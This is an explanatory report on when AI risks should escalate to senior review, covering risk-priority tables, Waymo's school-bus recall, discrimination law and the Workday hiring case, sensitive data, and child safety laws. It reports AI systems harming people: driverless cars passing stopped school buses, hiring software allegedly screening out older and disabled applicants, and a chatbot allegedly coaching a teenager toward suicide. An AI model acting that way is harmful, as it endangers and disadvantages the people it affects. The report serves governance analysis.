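| Lethal, less rare, easy to catch | 10, 4, 2 | 80 | High |

The nuisance no longer ranks above the lethal fault, but the lethal fault is still rated low. Any fault with an occurrence rating of 1 is rated low, however deadly or hard to detect it is.

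The older method handled this case better. According to Quality Digest (2020), engineers had to give attention to any fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its overall score. This severity trigger covered the lethal fault that the new table rates low. A company that relies on the table alone ranks its faults better than before, but it no longer has a rule that overrides the ranking for the most severe ones.

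The table changes which faults get attention. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and compared the table with a cut-off of 100. The table gave 3,199 combinations a high priority, but 249 of these fell below the cut-off, so engineers who used the old number would have passed over them. Another 625 were above the cut-off but had a low priority. These proportions are only a rough guide, because the simulation used every rating about equally often and real factories don't.

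### Waymo and the school buses

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going round a stopped school bus. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo told the regulator that it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, and filed a formal recall on 10 December.

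On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into whether the update had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of Waymo's fleet (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The defect could make a car pass a school bus after first slowing down or stopping for it (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the update. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

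The inquiry is not a finding against Waymo. The company says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026, and it reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its…* The fact that most incidents came after the update doesn't prove that the update failed to help, since the count probably covers many more months after the update than before. Incidents per stopped bus would be a more useful figure, but even the total number of incidents is not public.

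Whether to escalate depends on what people knew in October 2025. The path to injury was short and obvious: the car passes the bus, a child steps out, and the car hits the child. The first step had already been recorded on video. The risk score could still have been low, because with no collisions on record, an assessor might have rated a child's death as rare. Under the benefits office's rules, a project lead could then have approved the software update alone.

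Waymo wrote the software and ran the cars, so its executives could have kept the cars off school routes during bus hours until tests showed that the update worked. Senior people may well have approved the update, but approval alone would not have found the bug. To make a difference, a senior reviewer would have had to demand trials with staged bus stops or restrict the service in the meantime, which an engineering team may have no authority to do.

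The case also shows why one review is not enough. Under MIL-STD-882E, the proper authority must accept a risk again if experience shows that it is higher than first thought. An office should apply its trigger the same way, so that a reported incident on a known path sends the system back to the board with the evidence for any fix.

### Ambulances, doses and safety devices

Some systems could cause injury only indirectly. Suppose an ambulance service uses AI to draw up its crew rotas. The tool leaves a night shift one crew short, nobody notices until the evening, and a patient in cardiac arrest waits 25 minutes. Any ambulance manager would recognise that sequence of events, so the trigger applies, even though the tool has no contact with patients and other causes contribute to the delay. The trigger does not apply to the service's payroll software, because a manager would be surprised if a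 late salary led someone to resign and left a shift uncovered.

A pharmacy's chatbot that tells a parent to give a child an adult dose meets the test, even though it only provides information and the parent decides what to give. IEC takes the same position on medical devices, and tells manufacturers to consider misleading information that could cause inappropriate treatment. Adding the warning "this is not medical advice" doesn't remove the path to harm. A furniture shop's chatbot probably doesn't meet the test, because the shop has no reason to expect questions about medicine unless its logs show that customers ask them.

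The hardest case is a device that saves lives. Suppose a group of hospitals has an alarm that would detect dangerous infections early and prevent 26 deaths a year. The alarm can also fail to sound, and nurses who rely on it may then miss a patient they would once have checked. Because this harm is foreseeable, the alarm goes to the board. During a two-week review, an average of one patient would die whom the alarm would have saved.

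The review could still be worth doing. If it has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 30 people, it saves 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 lives on average. But if the board meets only once a quarter, a 13-week delay in introducing the alarm would lead to 6.5 deaths on average. The hospitals should keep the trigger and shorten the wait, for example by naming an executive who can decide within two days and allow a supervised start on a few wards. They should also apply the trigger to any decision to switch the alarm off, since that could also cause injuries.

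### Systems that are safer than people

Requiring a board's approval for a machine can lead to more injuries if the machine is safer than the people doing the work now. Human drivers crash and tired nurses misread charts, but their work continues without such approval. This applies Sunstein's objection to precaution, that precautions carry risks of their own, to physical injuries. If a driverless service would cause 60 injuries a year where human drivers cause 100, each month of delay means about three additional injuries.

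That is a good reason for the board to decide quickly and to consider the human injury rate when it does. It is a weaker reason to let safer systems skip the review, because somebody has to establish that they are safer. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. By the same arithmetic as the benefits office's test on 1,000 past cases, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars do better. Injuries are more common than deaths, so they give an answer sooner, but a new system has no record of either.

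A good average safety record can also hide a particular fault. Even if Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, children getting off school buses face the risk from this defect, while much of the benefit goes to passengers on other roads. Unlike one human driver's habit of ignoring stopped buses, a fault in shared software can recur in nearly 2,900 cars. Shared software also lets engineers correct the whole fleet at once if they find a remedy that works.

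A board can avoid repeatedly reviewing a proven system by approving it for a fixed period, on condition that its injury rate stays below the human rate. The project team could then release routine updates without asking the board. If a new way of causing injury emerged, the approval would lapse for the affected use, regardless of the average injury rate.

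## Unlawful discrimination and misuse of sensitive data

The next two conditions on the benefits office's list, unlawful discrimination and misuse of sensitive data, are harder for staff to check. A caseworker can see without special training how a suspended payment could put someone in hospital, but deciding whether discrimination is unlawful or data has been misused means applying the law to the facts.

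### Biased outputs, unequal outcomes and unlawful discrimination

The payment system's output is biased if its errors fall more heavily on one group, for example if it wrongly flags disabled claimants twice as often as others. An unequal outcome is a difference in what finally happens to people, such as a larger share of disabled claimants losing their payments. This can happen without biased output, perhaps because disabled claimants' circumstances change more often and the system flags the changes correctly. Biased output may also not lead to an unequal outcome, if caseworkers catch the extra errors. Unlawful discrimination is a breach of a particular law, and whether a breach has occurred depends on the trait, the setting and the organisation's reasons.

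*Potential Harms and Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI* (Ezzell, 2025) separates harms that US civil rights law generally forbids from harms that are typically legal but unfair. A hiring tool that excludes candidates by birth year is classed as illegal. A tool that filters candidates by how near they live to the workplace, and so excludes people of colour, is classed as unfair. Ezzell notes that the classification can change with the legal regime. A court might well find the distance filter unlawful, for example, if the employer had no real need for staff who live nearby.

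In *Failing Our Youngest*, Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) audited a Danish model that scored the risk of maltreatment for children reported to social services. Two municipalities had tried it on 208 cases. The model gave older children higher scores, a bias that may or may not have been unlawful. A two-year-old with no earlier history who is reported as a victim of physical or sexual abuse scores 7 out of 10. A 17-year-old with no history scores 8, even if the report does not involve abuse, a crime or a parent's substance abuse.

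Hansen and colleagues call this age-based discrimination, but that is the auditors' judgement, not a court's. The EU's directive on age discrimination covers employment, not child protection, so a lawyer would have to find another rule that the model broke. The score could therefore be lawful even if it is badly wrong for small children.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, such as race, sex or disability. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts people with the trait at a particular disadvantage, without adequate justification. These are EU terms. American lawyers call roughly the same ideas "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact", though the legal tests differ.

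If the payment system added points to a score because the claimant was disabled, that would be direct discrimination. If it flagged everyone who had missed two appointments, the rule would look neutral, but disabled claimants might miss more appointments because they are more often in hospital. Under the EU test, the office would have to show that the rule served a legitimate aim and was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A US employer must show that a hiring practice with a disparate impact is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

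Software makes the distinction harder to draw because a model can learn to use a proxy, a piece of data that stands in for the trait. Rejecting pregnant applicants is direct sex discrimination in EU law, since only women can be pregnant. A gap in someone's employment history is a much weaker proxy for disability, because people also stop work to study or to care for a parent. Developers may not know that their model uses either proxy.

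### Asking for a legal judgement

An engineer can measure how often the system flags each group, but the measurement doesn't settle whether the difference is lawful. If the trigger reads "the system discriminates unlawfully", a project lead who believes the system is lawful will never escalate it. The trigger should instead rest on facts that the lead can check. It could apply to any system that helps decide who gets work, credit, housing or benefits, if at least one of these is true:

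- The system uses a protected trait or an obvious proxy for one.
- A test has found that groups have different selection rates or error rates.
- Nobody has run such a test.

Without the last condition, a team could avoid the trigger by not testing.

A lawyer from outside the project team then writes an opinion. If the system is plainly unlawful, the law bans it and the board cannot approve it. If it is plainly lawful, the office could let the lawyer return it to the ordinary route with a written release, which would make the trigger a rebuttable presumption. The board would decide the cases in between.

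The argument for overriding the score is simpler here than in Dworkin's theory of rights, because an organisation has a legal duty not to discriminate and cannot cancel it by showing that the system saves money. A score can hide a breach if staff rate the likelihood of a lawsuit instead of the likelihood of discrimination. Lawsuits over hiring software are rare, partly because many applicants don't know that an employer used it, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. A low score could therefore mean only that discrimination is unlikely to be discovered.

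However, the law is often uncertain. US federal courts disagree about whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The trade publication HR Dive reports that the appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that they cannot, while a California district court held in 2017 that they can. An employer could therefore face such a claim over a hiring tool in San Francisco but not over the same tool in Chicago.

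The test for indirect discrimination also considers benefits, since a court asks whether the organisation's aim justifies the disadvantage. So the argument from legal duty is strongest for direct discrimination. For indirect discrimination, the organisation may count a benefit only as the law allows, and saving money will rarely be enough.

A lawyer may conclude that a court would probably uphold the system, but that there is perhaps a 30% chance it would not. Huemer's difficulty with absolute rules applies here, because a board that refused every system with some chance of being unlawful would approve very few. The board can reasonably consider how strong the legal case is and how badly people would suffer if it turned out to be wrong, but it should not consider how likely the organisation is to escape a lawsuit.

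### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact in hiring. An employer divides a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. A result below four-fifths is generally evidence of disparate impact.

Suppose a hiring tool selects 48 of 80 men and 12 of 40 women:

- Men: 48 ÷ 80 = 60%
- Women: 12 ÷ 40 = 30%
- Ratio: 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5

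The ratio is far below 0.8. If men and women had equal prospects, a gap this large would appear by chance only about twice in a thousand trials.

Now suppose the tool selects 3 of 5 men and 2 of 5 women. The rates are 60% and 40%, and the ratio of 0.67 also fails the rule. But five places can't be split equally between two groups. Since 3 to 2 is the most equal split possible, this failure is almost no evidence of bias.

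Even the larger numbers don't prove discrimination. The 120 people might have applied for two different jobs:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 42 of 56 | 3 of 4 | 75% for both |
| Office | 6 of 24 | 9 of 36 | 25% for both |
| Total | 48 of 80 | 12 of 40 | 60% for men, 30% for women |

Men and women have identical rates within each job. The overall gap appears because most of the women applied for the job that was harder to get. An employer should still ask why so few women applied to the warehouse, but changing the tool would not help.

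The rule can also miss a real problem. Suppose the payment system wrongly suspends 4% of disabled claimants and 2% of others. If the office compares the shares who keep their payments, the ratio is 96 ÷ 98 = 0.98, which passes easily, even though disabled claimants are wrongly suspended at twice the rate of others. The office should therefore compare the rates of harm, and treat a system as untested if the sample is too small to tell a real gap from chance. New York City's law on hiring audits also relies on such ratios, so employers there can face the same problems.

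### EU law and the US federal retreat

EU protection against discrimination depends on the trait. The directive on race covers work, social protection, and goods and services, including housing, while the directive on disability, age, religion and sexual orientation covers only work. If the payment system in an EU city flagged a claimant because of ethnic origin, the claimant could rely on the race directive, but one flagged because of a disability would depend mainly on national law.

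*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains that Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for bias and to take corrective measures. For systems on the Annex III list, this duty does not begin until December 2027, but discrimination law already applies to them.

The US federal government has largely withdrawn from this area. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The EEOC's guidance on adverse impact from hiring algorithms is also gone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

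An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however, and Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue. The law firm Fisher Phillips expects federal agencies to bring few or no new cases on this theory, but it expects more claims from state agencies and more private class actions.

### Colorado's law after the repeal

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. It drops the first law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The new law is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit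 by the AI company xAI could delay it.

The law applies to technology that "materially influences" a decision about education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential public services and benefits. The technology's output must affect the decision and be more than a trivial factor in it. This test is easier to meet than the "principal basis" test in the federal memorandum M-25-21.

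An organisation must tell people in advance that it uses such technology. After a decision that goes against someone, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person can ask it to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, though human review is required only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

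The privacy group EPIC objects that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use automated decisions and gives individuals no right to sue. The law also exempts fraud prevention, so a company running a payment system like the benefits office's might argue that the system detects fraud and needs no notices.

Under Colorado's new law, both the developer of a system and the organisation that uses it can be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, in proportion to their fault. The developer is liable only if its customer used the system as intended. Giving every required notice is not a defence. The law also voids any contract clause that makes one party pay for the other's own discrimination, which limits an organisation's ability to transfer this risk to a supplier.

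This law therefore doesn't require a company in Colorado to check for discrimination before launch, but the company can still lose a lawsuit afterwards. Its own escalation trigger may be the only rule that requires that check.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case concerns Workday, whose software helps employers sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after companies that used the software rejected him more than 100 times. Some applicants were rejected within hours, and they question whether any person had looked at their applications. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also say the mention of Morehouse College on Mobley's résumé could have indicated his race.

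Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let the disparate-impact claims continue. Her May 2025 *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so they could join the age claim. More than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, she refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as employment gaps.

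The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring nationwide class claims, and Workday opposed the request on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's filings. Workday argues that it is only a vendor, that each employer switches on and configures the features, and that anyone judging its role would have to do so job by job. It also asks the judge to break up the age group, arguing that there is "no evidence" that its AI scored most of the people in it. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

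Workday's demand for a job-by-job analysis has some merit, as the warehouse example shows. Figures pooled from hundreds of employers could suggest a bias that no single job has, or hide one that many jobs share. Workday also makes a weaker argument, that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected everywhere, so their reports would look similar whether or not the feature made things worse. A useful comparison would cover everyone who applied, including those who got the jobs.

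Workday says it tests its products rigorously for harm to protected groups. The applicants cannot check this, because the court ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. This matters for an escalation trigger that requires a legal opinion, because if lawyers direct the tests, a company may test more candidly in the expectation that the results will stay confidential, but the people affected may never see them. The board should at least receive the figures and not just a lawyer's assurance, and an employer that buys such a tool should obtain or run a test it can rely on in court.

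### When jurisdictions differ

A firm that hires in Colorado, California and Germany is better off with one broad discrimination trigger than with a different one for each place. Using the broad trigger where the law is weak adds only a few reviews, and the lawyer's answer can still vary from place to place.

That lawyer needs to know where the applicants live, where the employer makes its decisions and where the supplier operates. In June 2026, Workday argued that California's discrimination law did not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. Judge Lin rejected the argument because the allegedly unlawful conduct took place at the company's California headquarters.

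If a firm can satisfy both a strict law and a lenient one, following the strict one everywhere is usually simplest, because the firm then needs only one version of the tool and one set of tests. The federal retreat from enforcement is a poor reason for an American employer to do less, because private claims continue and another administration could resume enforcement while old hiring records still exist.

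Sometimes no country's rule is the strictest. An employer could remedy indirect discrimination by giving women a lower pass mark to close the gap between men's and women's test results. But that would be direct discrimination, and since 1991 US federal law has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores by sex or race in employment tests. The employer can instead change the test for everyone, for example by dropping a question that causes the gap and doesn't predict performance. If it cannot find a version that is lawful in every country, it needs separate versions, and it should not launch in a country where none is lawful.

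### Sensitive data and inferred traits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories cover data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, along with genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. They do not include age or sex, which discrimination law protects, or bank details, which many people consider sensitive.

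The EU's Court of Justice has also applied the rules to facts that someone could infer. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law under which officials' published declarations could name a spouse or partner. The court treated those names as sensitive data because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. In 2024 it treated orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies as health data, even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

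A benefits office could easily gather sensitive data without meaning to. Bank statements may show a union subscription, a donation to a mosque or a purchase from a maternity shop. A model trained on the statements can use these facts even if the database has no field called "union member" or "pregnant".

This reasoning, taken to its limit, would make almost any record sensitive, since a surname or postcode gives some clue to ethnic origin. A trigger based on the presence of sensitive data would also send every hospital project to the board. The office needs a trigger for misuse that, like the one for discrimination, should rest on facts staff can check. It could apply if a system uses sensitive data for a new purpose, shares them with a new recipient, or infers a sensitive trait that the person did not disclose.

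| Use in the benefits office | Does the trigger apply? |
|---|---|
| Health records, to calculate a disability supplement | No, claimants supplied them for this |
| The same records, to predict who will lose entitlement | Yes, this is a new purpose |
| The same records, sent to a software supplier | Yes, this is a new recipient |
| Postcodes, to assign each claimant to the nearest office | No, the system infers nothing sensitive |
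| Postcodes, to estimate claimants' ethnic origin | Yes, the system infers a sensitive trait |

A case that meets the trigger may still be lawful. The board needs to know which legal ground the office relies on, whether claimants would expect the new use, and whether the system would work nearly as well without the data. A project that doesn't meet the trigger still needs ordinary security, because a thief can misuse health records even if the office had good reason to hold them.

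### When the two triggers conflict

The office now has one trigger for checking whether anyone has tested for discrimination, and another that discourages staff from using the data the test requires. Testing whether the payment system wrongly flags disabled claimants more often requires knowing which claimants are disabled. Van Bekkum treats this as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

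Leaving a trait such as race or age out of the data doesn't prevent discrimination, because a model can still learn from college names and employment gaps. Without the trait, nobody can measure the effect. Workday says its technology looks only at job qualifications and not at race, age or disability. According to the company, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data it had handed over contained no ages. The EU's special-category rules would not have prevented that analysis, since age is not a special category, but they would apply to a test for race or disability.

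An office without data on ethnic origin could estimate it from surnames and postcodes. The estimates would be wrong for many people, and making them would itself meet the sensitive-data trigger. Asking claimants to volunteer the information is more respectful, but those who fear losing their payments, whose answers matter most, may be the least willing to respond.

### The EU's wider permission for bias testing

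The AI Act of 2024 included a narrow exception that let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias, if this was strictly necessary. DATUREX's *Recital 70*, a copy of the explanatory text, gives the legal basis as a "substantial public interest" under the GDPR. The exception did not cover organisations that only used a system (deployers) or any system outside the high-risk category.

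The European Union's 2026 amendment moved the permission to a new Article 4a and widened it. The law firm Paul Weiss explains that deployers can now use it too, and it extends to AI systems and models that are not high-risk. If the benefits office were in the EU and had bought its payment system from a supplier, it could rely on the permission to run its own test.

The EU's two data protection bodies had asked in January 2026 for a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reports. The conditions are fairly strict:

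- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough for the test.
- The organisation replaces names with codes where it can, and limits who has access.
- It does not pass the sensitive data to third parties or let them see it.
- It deletes the data promptly once the purpose is served.
- It records why the processing was strictly necessary and why nothing else would do.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the amendment doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty under Article 10, but most other organisations can choose not to use the permission. Data protection law otherwise continues to apply, so the office would still need to keep the data secure and tell claimants how it uses the data. The EU is separately considering changes to the GDPR.

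Suppose the office links disability records to 2,000 past cases, in a copy that only two analysts can open. They find that the system wrongly flagged 16 of 400 disabled claimants (4%) and 32 of 1,600 others (2%), a gap that chance would seldom produce. Synthetic claimants could not have revealed this, because they would show only the patterns their designer had put in. The analysts record the result and delete the copy.

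Correcting the fault may be harder than finding it, because the supplier controls the model and, under the ban, the office can't share the disability records with the supplier. The office can send the error rates and ask for a change, then repeat the test on the new version. If the supplier needs case-level data to find the cause, its engineers might have to send their code to the office's analysts to run.

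Both triggers would send this test to the director's board, which should consider them together. A privacy team deciding alone could veto the test, and the discrimination would then continue unmeasured, while an equality team deciding alone might collect more data than it needs. The board can avoid a new hearing for every test by approving a standing procedure that fixes the sample size, the people with access and the deletion date. Keeping the disability field later to make the system's predictions more accurate would be a new purpose, so the project team would have to come back to the board.

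## Children and other vulnerable users

The fourth condition on the benefits office's list depends on who the system reaches. Vulnerable people are more likely than most to suffer a particular harm, or less able to avoid it or recover from it. The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers those due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. An escalation trigger also needs to cover temporary crises, such as a bereavement, an eviction or a manic episode, which can make any adult easy to mislead for a few weeks.

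An organisation can often find out a user's age, but it rarely knows whether the user is in crisis. A benefits office, by contrast, knows that nearly all its claimants are in a weak economic position, so a trigger for "any system that affects vulnerable people" would send every project to the board. The trigger therefore has to specify how the system reaches people and what it could do to them.

### Three tests for children

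A company may design a system for children, children may use a system meant for adults, or a system may affect children who never touch it. A separate test for each catches different systems:

| System | Designed for children? | Likely that children use it? | Affects children who don't use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading tutor for seven-year-olds | Yes | Yes | No |
| General-purpose chatbot | No | Yes | Sometimes |
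| Danish model that scored the risk of maltreatment | No | No | Yes |
| The benefits office's payment system | No | No | Yes, through a parent's income |

Staff can easily check from the marketing whether a product is designed for children, but a company can avoid this design test by writing "adults only" in its terms of service. The UK Information Commissioner's Office uses the wider usage test in its children's code, which applies to online services that children are likely to access. A project team can look for evidence that children use the product in user surveys, app-store ratings or a surge in questions about homework.

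Age checks and parental controls don't help the children in the last two rows, because adults run those systems. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* instead forbids staff to use AI for grading, behaviour monitoring, or decisions such as placement and promotion. Read literally, the third test covers almost anything that affects a parent. An office could limit it to systems that inform a decision about a child, or about the income, home or care of a child's household.

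### Reasons for a lower threshold

Children have less practice spotting manipulation and may mistake a chatbot's flattery for friendship. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which reports on a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, describes children's cognitive, emotional and moral capacities as still developing, which leaves them more open to sustained influence. An adult in a manic episode may temporarily have similar trouble.

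Children also have less power to complain. A twelve-year-old generally needs an adult to bring a lawsuit, and may be hiding the conversations from the parent who would bring it. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe for children. The harm can also last longer, since a child who falls behind in reading at seven may struggle in other subjects for years.

The last reason is that a test on users in general may include too few children to show much about them. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 1,000 people, 20 of them under 18, and finds no serious failure. By the same arithmetic as in the benefits office's test on past cases, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3% for users like the whole group, but only that it is below about 14% for users like the 20 children.

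Giving harms to children a higher severity rating instead may not send them to senior review. Raising severity from 4 to 5 at a likelihood of 2 only moves the score from 8 to 10, and a team manager still decides. It also leaves the likelihood rating unchanged, and nobody has measured that likelihood for children.

These reasons don't apply equally to every vulnerable group. A blind adult is no easier to manipulate than anyone else, and may resent protection that nobody else has to accept. For disabled people, the gap in test data is often the better reason, for example if a company has tested a voice system on hardly anyone with a speech impairment.

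### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. The third is converted here using the same total.

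| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added to get a total. They cover users of all ages, and OpenAI gave no separate figures for children. Others have sometimes misreported the numbers. For example, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes the 0.07% as including suicidal thinking, which OpenAI counted separately and found to be more common.

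Detection is difficult because the signs are rare. Suppose 7 users in 10,000 are in a psychotic or manic state, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. For every 10,000 users, it would flag about 6 correctly and 10 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

These figures suggest that ChatGPT has very many opportunities to make a crisis worse, even one it didn't cause. They don't show that it caused anyone's distress, because many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot, and OpenAI published no comparison with similar people who don't use one.

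They also expose a fault in risk scores: the result depends on whether the assessor considers one user or all users, and few forms specify which. The likelihood that a given user is in suicidal crisis is 0.15%, which would fall in the lowest likelihood category of the UK's National Risk Register. On the benefits office's grid, that gives 1 × 5 = 5, a low score that a project lead could approve. It is nearly certain that some user will be in crisis this week, which gives 5 × 5 = 25.

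The system's responses in those conversations matter more than the number of conversations. OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its automated grader rated 91% of the responses as meeting the company's standard, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many of 1.2 million people would get a response that fell short. The standard is also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who graded responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

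### Lawsuits and inquiries

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him towards his death. In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, because a safeguard that works many times can still fail later. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already listed long conversations among the areas where its safeguards needed strengthening.

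Other families and users have also sued. According to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*, a court has coordinated some of these cases into a single California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers plan to file more. Coordination puts related cases before one judge and is not a ruling on the claims.

In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

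Regulators have mostly been gathering information. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. It issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The Future Society notes that the UK regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations into sexualised deepfakes of children, which the EU's new bans now cover.

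Developers also changed their products. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 120-day plan that included stronger protections for teenagers and sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a more careful model. OpenAI introduced parental controls that September and began estimating users' ages in January 2026. In November 2025, Character.AI went further and stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats.

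OpenAI has since worked on recognising danger that builds up over many messages, which it calls a "difficult, long-term challenge". A reviewer who reads only single replies could miss this danger. A board that must approve a chatbot should therefore ask for tests on long conversations, including some with simulated teenagers.

### California's companion-chatbot laws

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires every operator to have a protocol on suicide and self-harm. *SB 1119* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) summarises the law's extra rules for minors, such as reminders to take a break and a duty to prevent sexually explicit material. Those rules applied only when an operator knew a user was a minor, so a company could avoid them by not finding out. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill,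 AB 1064, in October 2025 because he feared it might in effect ban minors from using chatbots.

On 10 September 2026 he signed a successor, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the law covers any chatbot able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, whether or not the company sells it as a companion. The law therefore probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. Customer service bots are exempt, so a chatbot that answers benefits claimants' questions might not be covered.

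An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. From July 2027, an operator that admits children must also do the following, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026):

- Assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable measures against those it finds.
- Limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications and no lasting memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.
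- Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, or discouraging a child from talking to a suitable adult.
- Respond to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by notifying a linked parent or giving the child a direct route to a crisis line.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators must alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but the statute allows an operator to offer the crisis line instead. It also prohibits operators from notifying a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger, which matters when a child's distress comes from abuse at home.

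The duty to reduce risks applies to any "reasonably foreseeable" risk of four kinds of harm to a child, whatever the risk's score: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, a highly offensive intrusion on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. This resembles the path test for physical injury. But the law doesn't require anyone senior to approve the release, though independent auditors will assess, among other things, whether the operator has given senior staff responsibility for its controls and the power to carry it out.

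The first audits are not due until January 2029, and operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* records that start-ups complained about costs during the debate on a sister bill, while the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego thought that bill too weak. The exemption eases the burden on start-ups, but it also lets a small company run a risky companion app for years without an audit. The company can still face penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, which comes to $50 million if the violation affects 10,000 children. Children who suffer actual harm from certain violations can also sue.

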